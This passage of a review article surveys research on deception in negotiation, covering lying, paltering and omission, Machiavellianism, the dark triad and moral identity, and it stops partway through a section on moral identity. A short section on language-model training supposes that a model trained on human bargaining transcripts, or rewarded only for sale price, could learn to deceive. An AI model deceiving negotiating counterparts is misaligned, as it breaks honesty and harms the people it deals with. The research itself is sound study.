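# Which Negotiators Lie: Machiavellianism, Moral Identity and Other Individual Differences

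## What counts as deception in a negotiation and how researchers find out who deceives

Deception in negotiation is the deliberate creation of a false belief in the other party, usually to get a better price or better terms. Psychologists and business-school researchers study it mostly through staged bargaining exercises, in which they give each participant a role, some private facts and a reason to want a good deal. Even when the facts and the money are the same, some participants lie and others do not. Explanations range from Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative outlook on other people, to moral identity, the importance someone attaches to being a moral person. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because language models learn from human writing, which includes records of people lying while they bargain.

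### Five answers about one car

Suppose a woman wants $6,000 for her used car but would take $5,000 rather than keep it. The $5,000 is her reservation price, the worst price a party would accept rather than walk away. Twice in the past year the car would not start and a mechanic had to fix it. The buyer doesn't know about her reservation price or the car's trouble starting. The car example comes from *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016), but the prices do not.

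Suppose a woman is selling a car that she knows doesn't start reliably, and the buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. If she says it never has, she is lying, because she knows the statement is false and means him to believe it. If she replies that the car drives very smoothly and that it started without trouble last week at five below zero Fahrenheit, she is telling the truth, but the buyer goes away thinking that the car starts reliably. Rogers and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. If the buyer never asks about problems but remarks that the car seems to run perfectly, and she doesn't correct him, she deceives him by omission.

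All of these count as deception, since in each case she intentionally causes or sustains a false belief. Because deception requires intent, a seller who has forgotten the repairs deceives nobody, even if her answer is wrong. Laypeople grasp the distinctions fairly easily. When Rogers and colleagues gave 100 Americans the definitions and nine examples to sort, they sorted 7.9 correctly on average.

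She might also decline to discuss the car's history and suggest that he bring his own mechanic. This refusal withholds information, but the buyer knows he lacks it, so it is not deception. It becomes deception if she words it so that he thinks she has answered "no". Warwick Business School tells managers that evasion is harder to detect and prove than a direct lie, though it is easier to notice when the listener clearly expects a direct answer.

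When they come to the price, he offers $5,200 and she says she cannot go below $5,800. By the definition above, this bluff is a lie, but many negotiators would not call it one. *Fifty Shades of Deception*, a research review by Gaspar, Methasani and Schweitzer, cites the legal scholar Richard Shell, who holds that misstating one's reservation price is so common that the other side should expect it. Inventing a material fact, such as a clean repair record, can amount to fraud. The review also quotes an old defence of bluffing, that a falsehood stops being one when everybody understands that nobody expects the truth. This defence has some force, but the bluff gains her nothing if he doesn't believe it, so if she hopes it will move his offer, she hopes he will at least half believe it.

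Researchers use different terms for deception, which matters when comparing results. In *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, Croson, Boles and Murnighan use "bluffing" only for promises and threats that the negotiator will not carry out, and classify a false bottom line as "misrepresentation".

### Why bargaining invites deception

The seller knows about the repairs and the $5,000. The buyer needs both facts and can easily get them only from her. She, in turn, depends on his word about his budget and the other cars he says he has seen. Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999) describe the resulting dilemma in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*. Sharing preferences can help two people find a deal that suits both, but in their experiments the negotiators who revealed theirs did worse.

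Deception can also pay directly. In *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson (2005) had 111 pairs play the owners of two rival tour companies. Each owner chose to run between one and seven tours in the same stretch of rainforest. An extra tour earned its owner $10,000 and cost the rival $20,000. One owner, the sender, decided how many tours to run and then wrote to the rival stating a number, which could be false. The message wasn't binding, so a purely rational rival would have ignored it, but the rivals did not. Those who received a false claim made about $55,000 in paper profit, against $86,000 for those who received an honest one. Deceptive senders made about $97,000 and honest senders $76,500. Part of that gap arose because the senders who lied also tended to run more tours.

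In a cleaner test, the experimenter decides who lies. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing. The buyer played the head of a residential development firm who secretly planned to develop this site commercially. When asked about the plans, the buyer told the truth, paltered (misled with true statements) or lied, as assigned beforehand. Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $46.5 million for those who heard the palter and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie. Part of the opportunity to deceive is that the target usually cannot tell. Before learning what the buyer really intended, the sellers trusted honest and deceptive buyers about equally.

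### Three ways to measure it

The least expensive measure is a questionnaire about which tactics people find acceptable. The best known, the Incidents in Negotiation Questionnaire, lists eighteen tactics, from exaggerating an opening offer to discrediting an opponent to the opponent's boss. Respondents rate how appropriate each tactic is on a scale from 1 to 7 and, in a second column, how likely they would be to use it. Researchers can survey hundreds of people this way and ask about acts they could not stage in a laboratory. The answers show what people condone or expect of themselves, but not what they do when real money is at stake. Respondents may also present themselves as more scrupulous or tougher than they are.

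*Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behavior and Its Consequences* (Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister, 2010) compared people's questionnaire answers with their behavior in a negotiation. Sixty-six graduate students filled in the questionnaire and, several weeks later, negotiated an office lease in pairs by e-mail. Three readers then searched the messages for four of the eighteen tactics. Students' approval of the tactics correlated so closely with their stated likelihood of using them (.70, on a scale explained below) that the researchers used only approval from then on. Approval correlated less closely with actual use, at .49. This figure fell to .33 when the researchers counted only approval of the four tactics the readers were looking for, although a closer match would be expected. The students on the side under study also thought it much more acceptable to exaggerate an offer than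 to misrepresent information, yet misrepresentation appeared more often in their messages.

Coding behaviour avoids the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. The researcher gives participants the facts, and can then compare what they say with the truth. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, asked people to sell a used iPod over a chat program and paid them 5% of the sale price. The iPod had twice frozen and lost all its music. Three coders, who did not know which question the buyer had asked, judged whether each seller admitted this. All three agreed on 211 of 219 replies.

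Coders can agree with one another even when it is unclear what they are measuring. They put a seller who talked happily about the protective case in the same category as one who flatly denied any fault, because neither admitted the fault. In the lease negotiation, the readers counted any claim that went beyond the briefing as misrepresentation, such as a boast that the company had grown 50% a year, which a student might have thought of as playing the part. The tour game avoids most of this ambiguity because the number chosen minus the number claimed gives the exact size of the lie. But even perfect coding of one negotiation records only one act, so it cannot distinguish a habitual liar from someone who lied only on that occasion.

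### How often people deceive

Researchers often cite the rates of deception from two other experiments. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, and looked for negotiators who pretended to want a different one so they could "concede" the issue in return for something else. Aquino and Becker (2005), in *Lying in Negotiations*, gave 192 MBA students incentives to lie in a business negotiation.

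| Experiment | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Croson and colleagues, repeated bargaining | Any deception | About 13% of the time |
| O'Connor and Carnevale, several issues at once | Feigning opposition on a shared interest | 28% of negotiations |
| Aquino and Becker, incentives to lie | Lying to the counterpart | 53% of negotiators |
| Schweitzer and colleagues, one written claim | Understating the number of tours | 57% of senders |
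| Rogers and colleagues, imagined car sale | Choosing a lie over the truth | 55% of sellers |
| Rogers and colleagues, imagined car sale | Choosing a palter over the truth | 71% of sellers |
| Minson and colleagues, iPod sale | Not admitting the fault | 11%, 39% or 92% of sellers |

Volkema and colleagues give the 13% figure for that experiment, and Rogers and colleagues give the 53% figure for theirs. Averaging this column would be misleading because some rows count people and others count negotiations or occasions. Someone who lies at one of ten opportunities is counted as a liar in a tally of people, but as honest 90% of the time in a tally of occasions. Volkema and colleagues found at least one of their four tactics in 94% of negotiations, but those tactics include exaggerated offers, so the figure doesn't show how common lying was.

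Whether people deceive also depends on what they have to say to do it. In the imagined car sale, 550 people chose which message to send to a buyer, with a real $1 bonus if the car sold. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of a sale. Half the participants could instead lie, for an 80% chance, and the other half could palter (mislead with true statements), for a 60% chance. More people chose to palter than to lie, even though paltering was less likely to earn the bonus, and they rated it as more ethical. An experiment that counts only false statements will miss a good deal of deception. Investigators have questioned Francesca Gino's data in other papers, and she is a co-author of this one. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled the data, three of her four co-authors state that she had no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not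 know.

Sellers' honesty varies most with what the buyer does. The three iPod figures differ only in the question the buyer asked: 8% of sellers admitted the fault when asked "What can you tell me about it?", 61% when asked "It doesn't have any problems, does it?", and 89% when asked "What problems does it have?" However, *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) found that while direct questions sharply reduce omissions, they may increase outright lies, since a seller who could have kept quiet must now say something.

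### Traits, situations and what a correlation means

Minson and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so each group of sellers contained roughly the same mix of honest and dishonest people. The situation therefore caused the jump from 8% to 89%. A trait, or disposition, is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. To find one, a researcher has to put people in the same situation and compare what they do. When 92% of sellers keep quiet, there is hardly any difference between them to explain. The middle question, which split the sellers 61 to 39, would be much better for studying traits.

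Researchers usually give participants a personality questionnaire days or weeks before the negotiation, so that participants do not connect the two and cannot adjust their answers to fit how they behaved. Everyone then plays the same role, with the same awkward fact to hide. Ideally the counterpart follows a script, because unscripted negotiators influence each other. In the lease negotiation, one side's use of tactics correlated with the other's at .42. Finally, coders who have not seen the questionnaires score the transcripts.

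Timing alone does not make something a trait. Schweitzer and colleagues rated how far each sender saw the tour dispute as a contest to win, and senders with a more competitive view told bigger lies. But the researchers treat this view as a response to that particular dispute, unlike social value orientation, the more stable weight a person gives to other people's payoffs.

Researchers cannot randomly assign personalities, so a trait study can show that a trait and lying are correlated but not that the trait causes the lying. Van Zant, Kennedy and Kray point out in *Does Hoodwinking Others Pay?* that when people choose whether to lie, those prone to guilt tend not to, so the liars are a selected group. Researchers who study how lying feels must correct for this selection, which is what trait researchers want to explain.

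Such studies mostly report their results as correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together steadily). Its square is the share of variance explained, or how much of the spread in one quantity goes with the spread in the other. In the tour game, the size of the sender's lie correlated at .69 with the rival's error about the sender's plans, so the lies account for about 48% of the variation in that error. The sender's competitive outlook correlated at .21 with the size of the lie, which squares to about 4%. Even a correlation of that size can mean a noticeable difference in the number of liars between high and low scorers.

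Small samples make these findings imprecise. The correlation of .49 between approving of deception and practicing it comes from 33 negotiators, and a standard calculation puts the plausible range for the true value between roughly .18 and .71.

### How a language model is trained

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing. The training procedure compares the model's prediction with what the writer actually wrote and shifts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. It does not directly check whether the text is true. If a buyer in a transcript asks about a car's problems and the seller denies them, training makes such denials more probable after such questions,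 though the transcript seldom shows whether the car was sound.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company that wants a sales agent might fine-tune a model on a few thousand negotiations, and the model will then write more like the negotiators in that set.

In reinforcement learning, the model negotiates without needing examples to copy, a person or program scores the result, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is only the sale price, a lie that raises the price gets the same score as a good argument that raises it by the same amount.

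## Machiavellianism and lying in bargaining

Since the 1960s psychologists have linked deceptive bargaining to Machiavellianism, a trait that combines a cynical view of people, willingness to manipulate them and indifference to conventional morality. Richard Christie, an American social psychologist, began the work in 1955 to understand people who manipulate others, such as political ideologues. He found that earlier researchers had written a lot about the followers of such people but very little about the leaders. He guessed that successful manipulators would feel little for the people they dealt with, care little about conventional morality, and have no serious mental illness or strong commitment to any ideology.

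Christie looked for material in old writers on power, including the Indian thinker Kautilya and the Chinese statesman Shang Yang, and settled on Niccolò Machiavelli, whose treatise *The Prince* (1513) recommends deceit and cruelty to rulers who want to stay in power. Christie wrote statements in Machiavelli's manner, asked people whether they agreed, and kept the statements that best distinguished respondents from one another. He and his colleague Florence Geis published the results in 1970 as *Studies in Machiavellianism*. The trait is named after Machiavelli but has nothing to do with his politics.

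### The Mach IV questionnaire

Most researchers still use the Mach IV version, which consists of 20 statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Some concern tactics, such as "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" or the advice to reveal the real reason for an action only when it is useful. Others concern human nature ("Anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble") or morality in general ("Most people who get ahead in the world lead clean, moral lives").

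Ten of the statements express the Machiavellian view and the other ten reject it. The scorer reverses the answers to the statements that reject it, so that a 7 for "There is no excuse for lying" counts as a 1, then sums all the answers and adds 20. Totals run from 40 to 160, and someone who gives the neutral answer throughout scores 100. *Machiavellian Individuals' Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game* (Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei, 2018) gives Christie and Geis's cut-offs as below 80 for low and above 120 for high.

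Researchers often ignore these cut-offs and instead split their own sample into high and low scorers. Szijjártó and colleagues compared roughly the bottom and top thirds of their university students, and classed those who scored above 103, barely past neutral, as "high Machs". A high Mach in such an experiment is more Machiavellian than the other students in the sample, but not necessarily a schemer by any absolute standard.

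A single total score also combines cynical views with manipulative tactics, which need not go together. A seller who believes that everybody cheats but tells the truth herself will get a middling score. *Two-Dimensional Machiavellianism* introduces a questionnaire that scores views and tactics separately. People with high tactics scores tended to be more psychopathic, less willing to return favours and readier to let the end justify the means in ethical dilemmas. High views scores were associated mainly with dislike of people, lower well-being and emotional instability. The tactics score seems more likely to predict lying. The Machiavellian Personality Scale (Dahling et al., 2009) divides the trait further, into amorality, desire for control, desire for status and distrust of others.

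### The ten-dollar game and the con game

Christie and Geis tested, mostly with games, whether people who agreed with such statements behaved differently. In the ten-dollar game, the experimenter put ten one-dollar bills in front of three players, one with a high Mach score, one with a middling score and one with a low score. The money would go to any two players who could agree on how to divide it, and the third would get nothing. Players could make offers, abandon them and tempt each other away from tentative deals until two of them held to one that the third could not break up.

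Across seven groups, the high Machs won $5.57 on average, the middle scorers $3.14 and the low Machs $1.29. If the trait made no difference, each would be expected to average $3.33. The high Mach was in the winning pair every time. With only seven groups, this is limited evidence, because a player chosen at random would have about a 6% chance of being in every winning pair. Still, the high Machs won more than four times as much as the low Machs.

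The con game was longer and more complicated. Again a high, a middle and a low scorer played together, this time on a board, and each held cards that made his position stronger or weaker. Two players could join forces and agree how to split the points, but either could desert his partner for a better offer. In some games the cards lay face up, and in others each player saw only his own. High Machs won the most points, and their lead was larger when the cards were hidden. Players in the hidden-card games were in much the same position as a buyer and seller who do not know each other's reservation prices.

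Christie and Geis concluded from these and other experiments that high Machs gain most under three conditions: they deal face to face, they have room to improvise what they say and when in ways that can change the result, and the situation stirs up emotions that have nothing to do with winning. These emotions distract low Machs, while high Machs keep their minds on the task, a detachment Christie and Geis called the "cool syndrome". In one experiment, students played legislators who traded votes. High Machs did better than low Machs when the bills concerned subjects the students felt strongly about, but not when the bills were trivial.

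None of these games measured how often players lied. A player who drops one partner for another has broken a promise, but he lied only if he never meant to keep it. He could also have won by making the first offer, by staying calm, or by being the first to notice who was about to be left out.

High Machs can earn more without deceiving anyone, by selfishly keeping more of what others entrust to them. Szijjártó and colleagues had 116 students play a computerized trust game for real money. In one round, the student received 1,000 forints (about $4) and decided how much to pass to an unseen partner, and the computer doubled the amount passed. In the other round, the student received money from the partner and decided how much to give back. The partner was really the experimenter, so everyone faced the same treatment. High and low Machs passed on nearly the same amounts, but high Machs gave back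 less (427 forints compared with 514) and finished with more (2,928 forints compared with 2,755).

Later bargaining experiments often have the same limitation. In 1985 William Fry had pairs bargain either in sight of each other or with their view blocked, which tests the first of the three conditions, but he scored the deals they reached. Shepperd and Socherman (1997), in *On the Manipulative Behavior of Low Machiavellians*, cite Huber and Neale (1986) among the evidence that high Machs are more persuasive bargainers. People can persuade with lies or with good arguments, so a measure of persuasiveness doesn't show which they used.

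### Lies in the laboratory and in a diary

Some early experimenters studied deception itself. Ralph Exline and colleagues paired each student with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters and drew the student into cheating on a task. The experimenter then accused them both. High Machs looked their accuser in the eye more than low Machs did. This suggests that they would be harder to catch, but it is little evidence of how often they would choose to lie. In another experiment, Geis, Christie and Nelson allowed students to manipulate a fellow participant. According to Shepperd and Socherman, high Machs used more manipulations than low Machs, and a greater variety of them. But not every manipulation is a lie, and the experimenters had condoned these.

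The best early evidence on lies that people tell on their own initiative comes from diaries. Kashy and DePaulo (1996), in *Who Lies?*, asked 77 students and 70 other adults to fill in personality questionnaires and then record, for a week, all their social interactions and every lie they told. They counted any intentional attempt to mislead as a lie, not only false statements. The students told about one lie in every three interactions and the other adults about one in every five, though seven people recorded no lies.

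Machiavellianism correlated with the rate of lying at .12 among the students and .23 among the other adults. Neither correlation was statistically significant alone, but the result for the two samples together was. A second questionnaire measured "social adroitness", a talent for steering people, often by indirect means, without the cynicism of the Mach scale. It correlated more strongly with lying, at .30 and .24. The comparison slightly disadvantages the Mach scale, because by mistake the participants answered a short 14-item version with "true" or "false" instead of rating each statement, which loses information.

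The correlation with Machiavellianism was .44 among the male students and slightly negative among the female students. Kashy and DePaulo checked twelve traits for sex differences, and this difference did not appear in their other sample, so it may not be real.

Machiavellian people also told a larger proportion of self-serving lies (.30 among students and .15 among the others). This result needs some care when applied to negotiators, because Kashy and DePaulo classified lies by who benefited. Their examples of lies told for others include one from a person who misstated a cost per square foot "to make money for the company". A salesperson who regularly deceives customers on an employer's behalf could therefore appear rather altruistic in such a diary study.

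### Cheating with and without the risk of getting caught

By the 2000s psychologists had begun to study Machiavellianism alongside psychopathy, which here means callousness and poor impulse control, and narcissism, a grandiose belief in one's own superiority. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named the three traits the dark triad in 2002. All three terms refer to traits that vary among ordinary people, not to clinical disorders. The traits overlap, and people who score high on any of them tend to score low on honesty-humility, a broad personality factor that runs from sincere and fair to manipulative and greedy.

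Psychopathic and Machiavellian people can both behave dishonestly, but *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad* (Jones and Paulhus, 2017) expected them to do so on different occasions. A psychopathic person finds an immediate reward hard to resist even when punishment is likely, whereas a Machiavellian person should weigh the gain against the danger. Jones and Paulhus tested this in five studies with 1,750 people, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

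In Study 1, participants answered personality questions and then called heads or tails for a small bonus. The instructions said a software fault allowed repeated flips and asked participants, in fairness, to flip only once. Jones and Paulhus had programmed the coin to lose twice and win on the third flip, so participants could win only by flipping again, which counted as cheating. In Study 2, they also warned half the participants that they would check at random for repeated flips and reject the work of anyone they caught. A rejection damages a worker's record on Mechanical Turk and can keep them from getting later jobs, so cheating for a 25-cent bonus was a serious risk.

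| Study and test | People | Cheated | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra coin flips, no warning | 292 | 13% | .18 | .23 | .21 |
| 2. Extra coin flips, no warning | 441 in both halves | 17% | .21 | .17 | Not significant |
| 2. Extra coin flips, warning of checks | | 10% | .05 | .15 | .10 |
| 3. Extra coin flips after a video | 501 | 20–22% | .13 | .14 | .15 |
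| 4. Overstating winnings | 254 | 8% | .24 | .24 | .05 |
| 5. Claiming to know invented terms | 262 | – | .05 | .11 | .18 |

The last three columns show each trait's correlation with cheating, or in Study 5 with the tendency to overclaim. People high in Machiavellianism cheated more than others when there was no warning, but this correlation nearly disappeared when there was one. Psychopathy still predicted cheating despite a warning.

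The evidence for this contrast is moderate. Each half of Study 2 had roughly 220 people. If the two true correlations were equal, a gap as large as the one between .21 and .05 would occur about 9% of the time, according to a standard test. In Jones and Paulhus's own analysis, which takes the other traits into account, the figure is 4.5%. Under the warning, the difference between the correlations for psychopathy and Machiavellianism was only marginally significant.

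Study 3 tested whether this caution takes effort. Participants watched a three-minute foreign-language interview with English subtitles. One group had to ignore the subtitles, which is tiring, and the others just watched. Then everyone played the coin game. People high in Machiavellianism cheated more after the tiring version, while tiredness did not significantly change the effect of the other two traits. Jones and Paulhus conclude that Machiavellians want to cheat and normally hold themselves back. This study deserves the least weight of the five. It relies on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs down with use, and Jones and Paulhus acknowledge that other researchers have had trouble reproducing such effects. Their summary also describes the cheating here as high-risk, but their account of the method mentions no new warning to participants.

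Someone who cheats by flipping a coin again tells nobody anything false and can easily think the first flip was bad luck. Study 4 comes closer to lying in a negotiation. Participants guessed which of three doors was the winner five times, at five cents a round. Jones and Paulhus told them that for privacy reasons the survey could not be linked to their accounts, so they would have to report their own wins to collect the bonus. Everybody won exactly one round, but 21 people reported more.

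Machiavellianism and psychopathy each correlated with this lie at .24, and each still predicted it when Jones and Paulhus controlled for the other. The correlation looks modest partly because so few people lied. It implies that the 21 liars averaged about 0.6 points higher on the five-point Machiavellianism scale than those who reported honestly; the whole sample averaged 3.0. Narcissism did not predict the lie. In Study 5, though, narcissistic people were the most likely to claim to recognise terms that Jones and Paulhus had made up, such as "restyllation". Because they answered anonymously and had nobody to impress, Jones and Paulhus treat this as self-deception.

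High Machs seem to lie more than other people when a lie is safe, but hardly more when it is dangerous. Kashy and DePaulo describe similar results from research before 1996, in which high Machs did not exploit people who might retaliate and did not cheat when they were likely to be caught. According to *The Dark Triad*, a page from Paulhus's laboratory at UBC, self-control keeps high Machs from much openly antisocial behaviour. Palomäki, Yan and Laakasuo (2016), in *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, cite an economic game in which high Machs behaved more selfishly than low Machs when nobody could punish them. In another, players had to accept or reject a proposed split of some money, and rejection left both with nothing. High Machs accepted unfair offers more readily than low Machs in a single round, where refusing only costs money, but resisted exploitation when the game was repeated.

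A high Mach selling a used car might well lie about the lowest price she would accept, which no buyer can check, yet admit to repairs that a local garage has on record. She would probably be more truthful with a dealer she expects to meet again. Most staged negotiations bring together strangers who will never do business again and who risk nothing by lying, so these experiments may well exaggerate the difference in lying between high Machs and other people in long commercial relationships.

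Jones and Paulhus's tests differ from bargaining in other ways too. The stakes were a few cents, and the money came from a research budget rather than from another negotiator. Participants could also cheat without persuading anyone. A negotiator's lie has to be believed to work, and people who are willing to lie are not necessarily good at it.

### Poker, feigned weakness and haggling online

Poker players expect deception, which removes the moral objection to it. Palomäki and colleagues reasoned that if high Machs deceive because it benefits them, they should also bluff more than low Machs in poker, where bluffing is acceptable and useful. The researchers recruited 490 players through online poker forums and gave them Dahling et al.'s scale, followed by four simulated hands of Texas Hold'em.

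The supplement to *Machiavelli as a Poker Mate* describes one of the hands, in which the player holds a pair of twos. The five shared cards are all higher, three of the four opponents have folded, and the pot stands at $295. The last opponent checks, or declines to bet. The player can check too, and probably lose, or bet heavily in the hope that the opponent will assume the player has a much better hand and fold. Palomäki and colleagues also asked the players whether each bet was a bluff, and counted it as one only if the player said it was.

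Players bluffed in about 45% of the hands on average, regardless of their overall Machiavellianism score. Players with higher scores bet more when they bluffed, by about $11 for each point on the seven-point scale, or $8 after controlling for age, sex, education and income. The effect is small, since the average bluff was $202, and Machiavellianism alone explained about 2% of the variation. The players were not betting their own money, and their only reward was a chance to win a $50 voucher.

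In poker, where bluffing breaks no rule, low Machs bluff as readily as anyone. This fits better with the idea that high Machs differ from others mainly in caring less about the rule against deceiving people than with the idea that they simply enjoy deception. A strategic player also need not bluff often, because opponents soon start calling the bets of anyone who bluffs too much.

The closest equivalent to a poker bluff in bargaining is a lie about one's reservation price, which many negotiators consider a normal part of bargaining. If the poker result carries over, low Machs will misstate their limits about as often as high Machs, and the two groups will differ more in how often they lie about material facts, such as whether a car starts. These experiments have not tested that prediction directly, and a study that counted both kinds of lie together would not reveal the pattern.

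High Machs also reported being more upset than other players when an opponent deceived them by betting weakly with a strong hand. Palomäki and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because high Machs are supposedly cool-headed. The answers describe feelings about losing in general, not behaviour at the table, but they are evidence against the idea that nothing disturbs high Machs.

Low Machs use one form of deception more than high Machs do. Shepperd and Socherman studied "sandbagging", in which a competitor pretends to be weaker than he is so that his opponent will relax. They first asked 198 students to imagine contests at tennis, darts or jogging. The students said they would try less hard against a disadvantaged opponent and expected opponents to do the same, so sandbagging could work. In a second experiment, with 66 participants, low Machs hid their ability when they were unsure they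 could otherwise win. High Machs preferred to show strength, even when appearing weak might have served them better. Shepperd and Socherman attributed this to the domineering style that goes with the trait.

Negotiators can also overstate or understate their strengths. A buyer might invent a rival offer, or claim to know nothing about cars so that the seller will be less guarded. An experiment that looks only for invented rival offers will find more deceivers among high Machs than one that also looks for false modesty.

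Online bargaining tests the first of Christie and Geis's conditions, face-to-face contact, by removing it. *Manipulators less convincing online than in person, UBC research shows* (UBC Okanagan News, 2016) describes a study by Lisa Crossley, Michael Woodworth and colleagues in which more than 200 Canadian students negotiated over concert tickets as buyers or sellers. The researchers randomly assigned them to negotiate in person or by computer. Students with high dark-triad scores did better face to face than online, and online they were 12.5% less successful than students with low scores.

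This fits the claim that high Machs need a live audience, but the result concerns the dark triad as a whole, so it could owe more to psychopathy or narcissism than to Machiavellianism. And Crossley and colleagues measured how well the students did financially, not how much they lied. Woodworth's explanation is that the other side can more easily "smoke out" a narcissist or psychopath without body language. It is just as possible that the high scorers lied no more than anyone else online but came across as unpleasant in writing. High scorers in Jones and Paulhus's studies cheated online for a bonus without difficulty, but they were dealing only with a computer.

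### Approving of lies and telling them

The evidence linking Machiavellianism to lying may be partly circular, because the Mach IV includes statements about whether lying is excusable. If people who say that lying is fine then lie, the correlation may show little more than that they described themselves accurately. In that case, their high Mach scores would explain little about why they lied.

The circularity objection has some force, but it doesn't explain all the findings. In Volkema and colleagues' lease negotiation, approval of deceptive tactics correlated only moderately with their use. Circularity also cannot explain the results of Jones and Paulhus's second study. Participants were randomly assigned to see the warning or not, so the two groups should have approved of dishonesty about equally, yet Machiavellianism predicted cheating only in the group that wasn't warned. Something other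 than general approval of cheating, most plausibly caution, must have kept the high Machs in the warned group honest.

The separate parts of Dahling et al.'s scale offer another check. The part closest to approving of deceit is amorality, with statements such as "I am willing to be unethical if I believe it will help me succeed". Palomäki and colleagues found that amorality predicted neither how often poker players bluffed nor how much they bet. Desire for control predicted how often they bluffed, and distrust of others predicted how much they bet. But bluffing in poker breaks no moral rule, so amorality may not have been relevant. The result would be more persuasive if it came from a negotiation in which lying was wrong.

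A proper test would give negotiators both a Machiavellianism scale and a questionnaire about their approval of specific tactics, and then count their lies. If the scale's items on cynicism and control predicted lying among people who approved of lying equally, the trait would explain some lying that stated approval does not. None of the experiments above ran this test.

The Mach IV could also make Machiavellianism look less important than it is, because it relies on people admitting that they would manipulate others. A careful manipulator might see no advantage in admitting this, and so would score low but lie often. Kashy and DePaulo tried to allow for this with a questionnaire that detects people who describe themselves too favourably. Among the non-student adults, this correction reduced the correlation between Machiavellianism and lying from .23 to .16. They warn, however, that it may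 also remove real differences between people, because some who claim to be unusually virtuous really are.

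## Moral identity and how incentives change its effect

The Mach IV measures how willing people are to manipulate others. A questionnaire that Karl Aquino and Americus Reed published in 2002, in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, measures how much being good matters to people. A person's moral identity is the picture they have of their own moral character. Almost everyone has one, and it is usually flattering, but some people care about it more than others. Two car sellers may both call themselves honest, for example, but only one of them may think of herself first of all that way, while the other mostly sees herself as a shrewd businesswoman.

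A seller who sees being moral as central to who she is should lie less when she bargains. Aquino and several colleagues argued that this is true only while she has her moral identity in mind, and that financial incentives tend to make her think about it less. If they are right, a bonus for a good deal reduces honesty most among the most scrupulous negotiators.

### The nine traits and the five statements

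Respondents first read a list of nine traits: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. They picture someone who has these traits and imagine how that person would think, feel and act, then rate their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. One statement describes being such a person as "an important part of who I am", another expresses a strong desire to have the traits, and a third states that having them would make the respondent feel good. The last two describe the traits as shameful or unimportant, so the scorer reverses those ratings. The average of the five ratings is the person's moral identity centrality, or how important being a moral person is to their view of themselves.

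The word "moral" does not appear in the questionnaire. *A social-cognitive approach to understanding gender differences in negotiator ethics* (Kennedy, Kray and Ku, 2017) reports that Aquino and Reed chose the traits by asking people what a moral person is like, and that at least 30% of respondents mentioned each one. This makes the list a fair record of what people mean by morality, but only one of the nine traits, honesty, is directly about telling the truth. A negotiator could score high because she cares about being kind and hardworking, yet see little wrong with a bluff.

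Aquino and Reed also wrote a second set of statements, about wanting to appear moral to others. Researchers who study lying mostly leave this set out because it predicts behaviour less consistently. In one of Aquino and Reed's studies, only the first set predicted who gave to a food drive.

Centrality is a stable trait, but moral identity accessibility, which is how present the moral self-view is in someone's mind at a given moment, can change within minutes. Asking people directly whether they are thinking about morality would make them think about it, so Aquino and his colleagues measure accessibility indirectly. Participants rank five short descriptions, including "a moral person", by how well each fits them at that moment.

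### Why money should matter

*Testing a Social-Cognitive Model of Moral Behavior* (Aquino, Freeman and colleagues, 2009) bases its theory on three premises. The first is that people want to act consistently with how they see themselves. A seller who thinks of herself as honest above all has to condemn herself if she lies, so she has more to lose by lying than a seller who cares less about honesty. On its own, this premise implies that people with high moral identity centrality lie less in every situation.

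The second premise is that everyone has many self-views (parent, colleague, student, friend) and can keep only a few in mind at once. This limits the first premise, because the moral self-view can guide behaviour only while it is accessible. For people whose moral identity is highly central, that self-view is accessible most of the time without prompting.

The third premise is that situations bring some self-views to mind and drive out others. Aquino and colleagues rely on research into values, in which psychologists asked people in many countries to rate their goals and arranged the goals in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Helping people without reward lay 192 degrees from financial success, almost directly opposite. A chance to win money should therefore bring an ambitious self-view to mind. Holding two conflicting self-views at once is uncomfortable,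 so the person drops one. Aquino and colleagues expect people usually to keep the ambitious one, since the situation called it up most recently and keeps reinforcing it.

A moral reminder should therefore mostly affect people with low centrality, who were not already thinking about morality, while a cash prize should mostly affect people with high centrality, who were already thinking about it.

The third premise is the least secure. The circle describes how goals relate on average across thousands of people, but a particular shopkeeper may be convinced that honesty brings customers back. Thinking about profit would not necessarily stop her from thinking about morality. Kennedy and colleagues also raise the possibility that morality and self-interest are independent, so that a person can care a great deal about both.

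### The job that will disappear

Aquino and colleagues tested the effect of money in two experiments with the same scenario. The participant plays a manager hiring for a job that will disappear in six months because of a reorganisation. The candidate does not know this, wants to stay in one job for at least two years, and will accept less pay for a spoken promise of stability. The manager has no other qualified applicants, and an empty post would hurt the manager's performance review.

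In Study 2, 55 business students filled in the questionnaire and read these instructions. Half also read that the manager who negotiated the lowest salary would win $100, while the other half read that the $100 would go to a manager drawn at random. Only the first group could therefore improve their chance of winning by bargaining hard.

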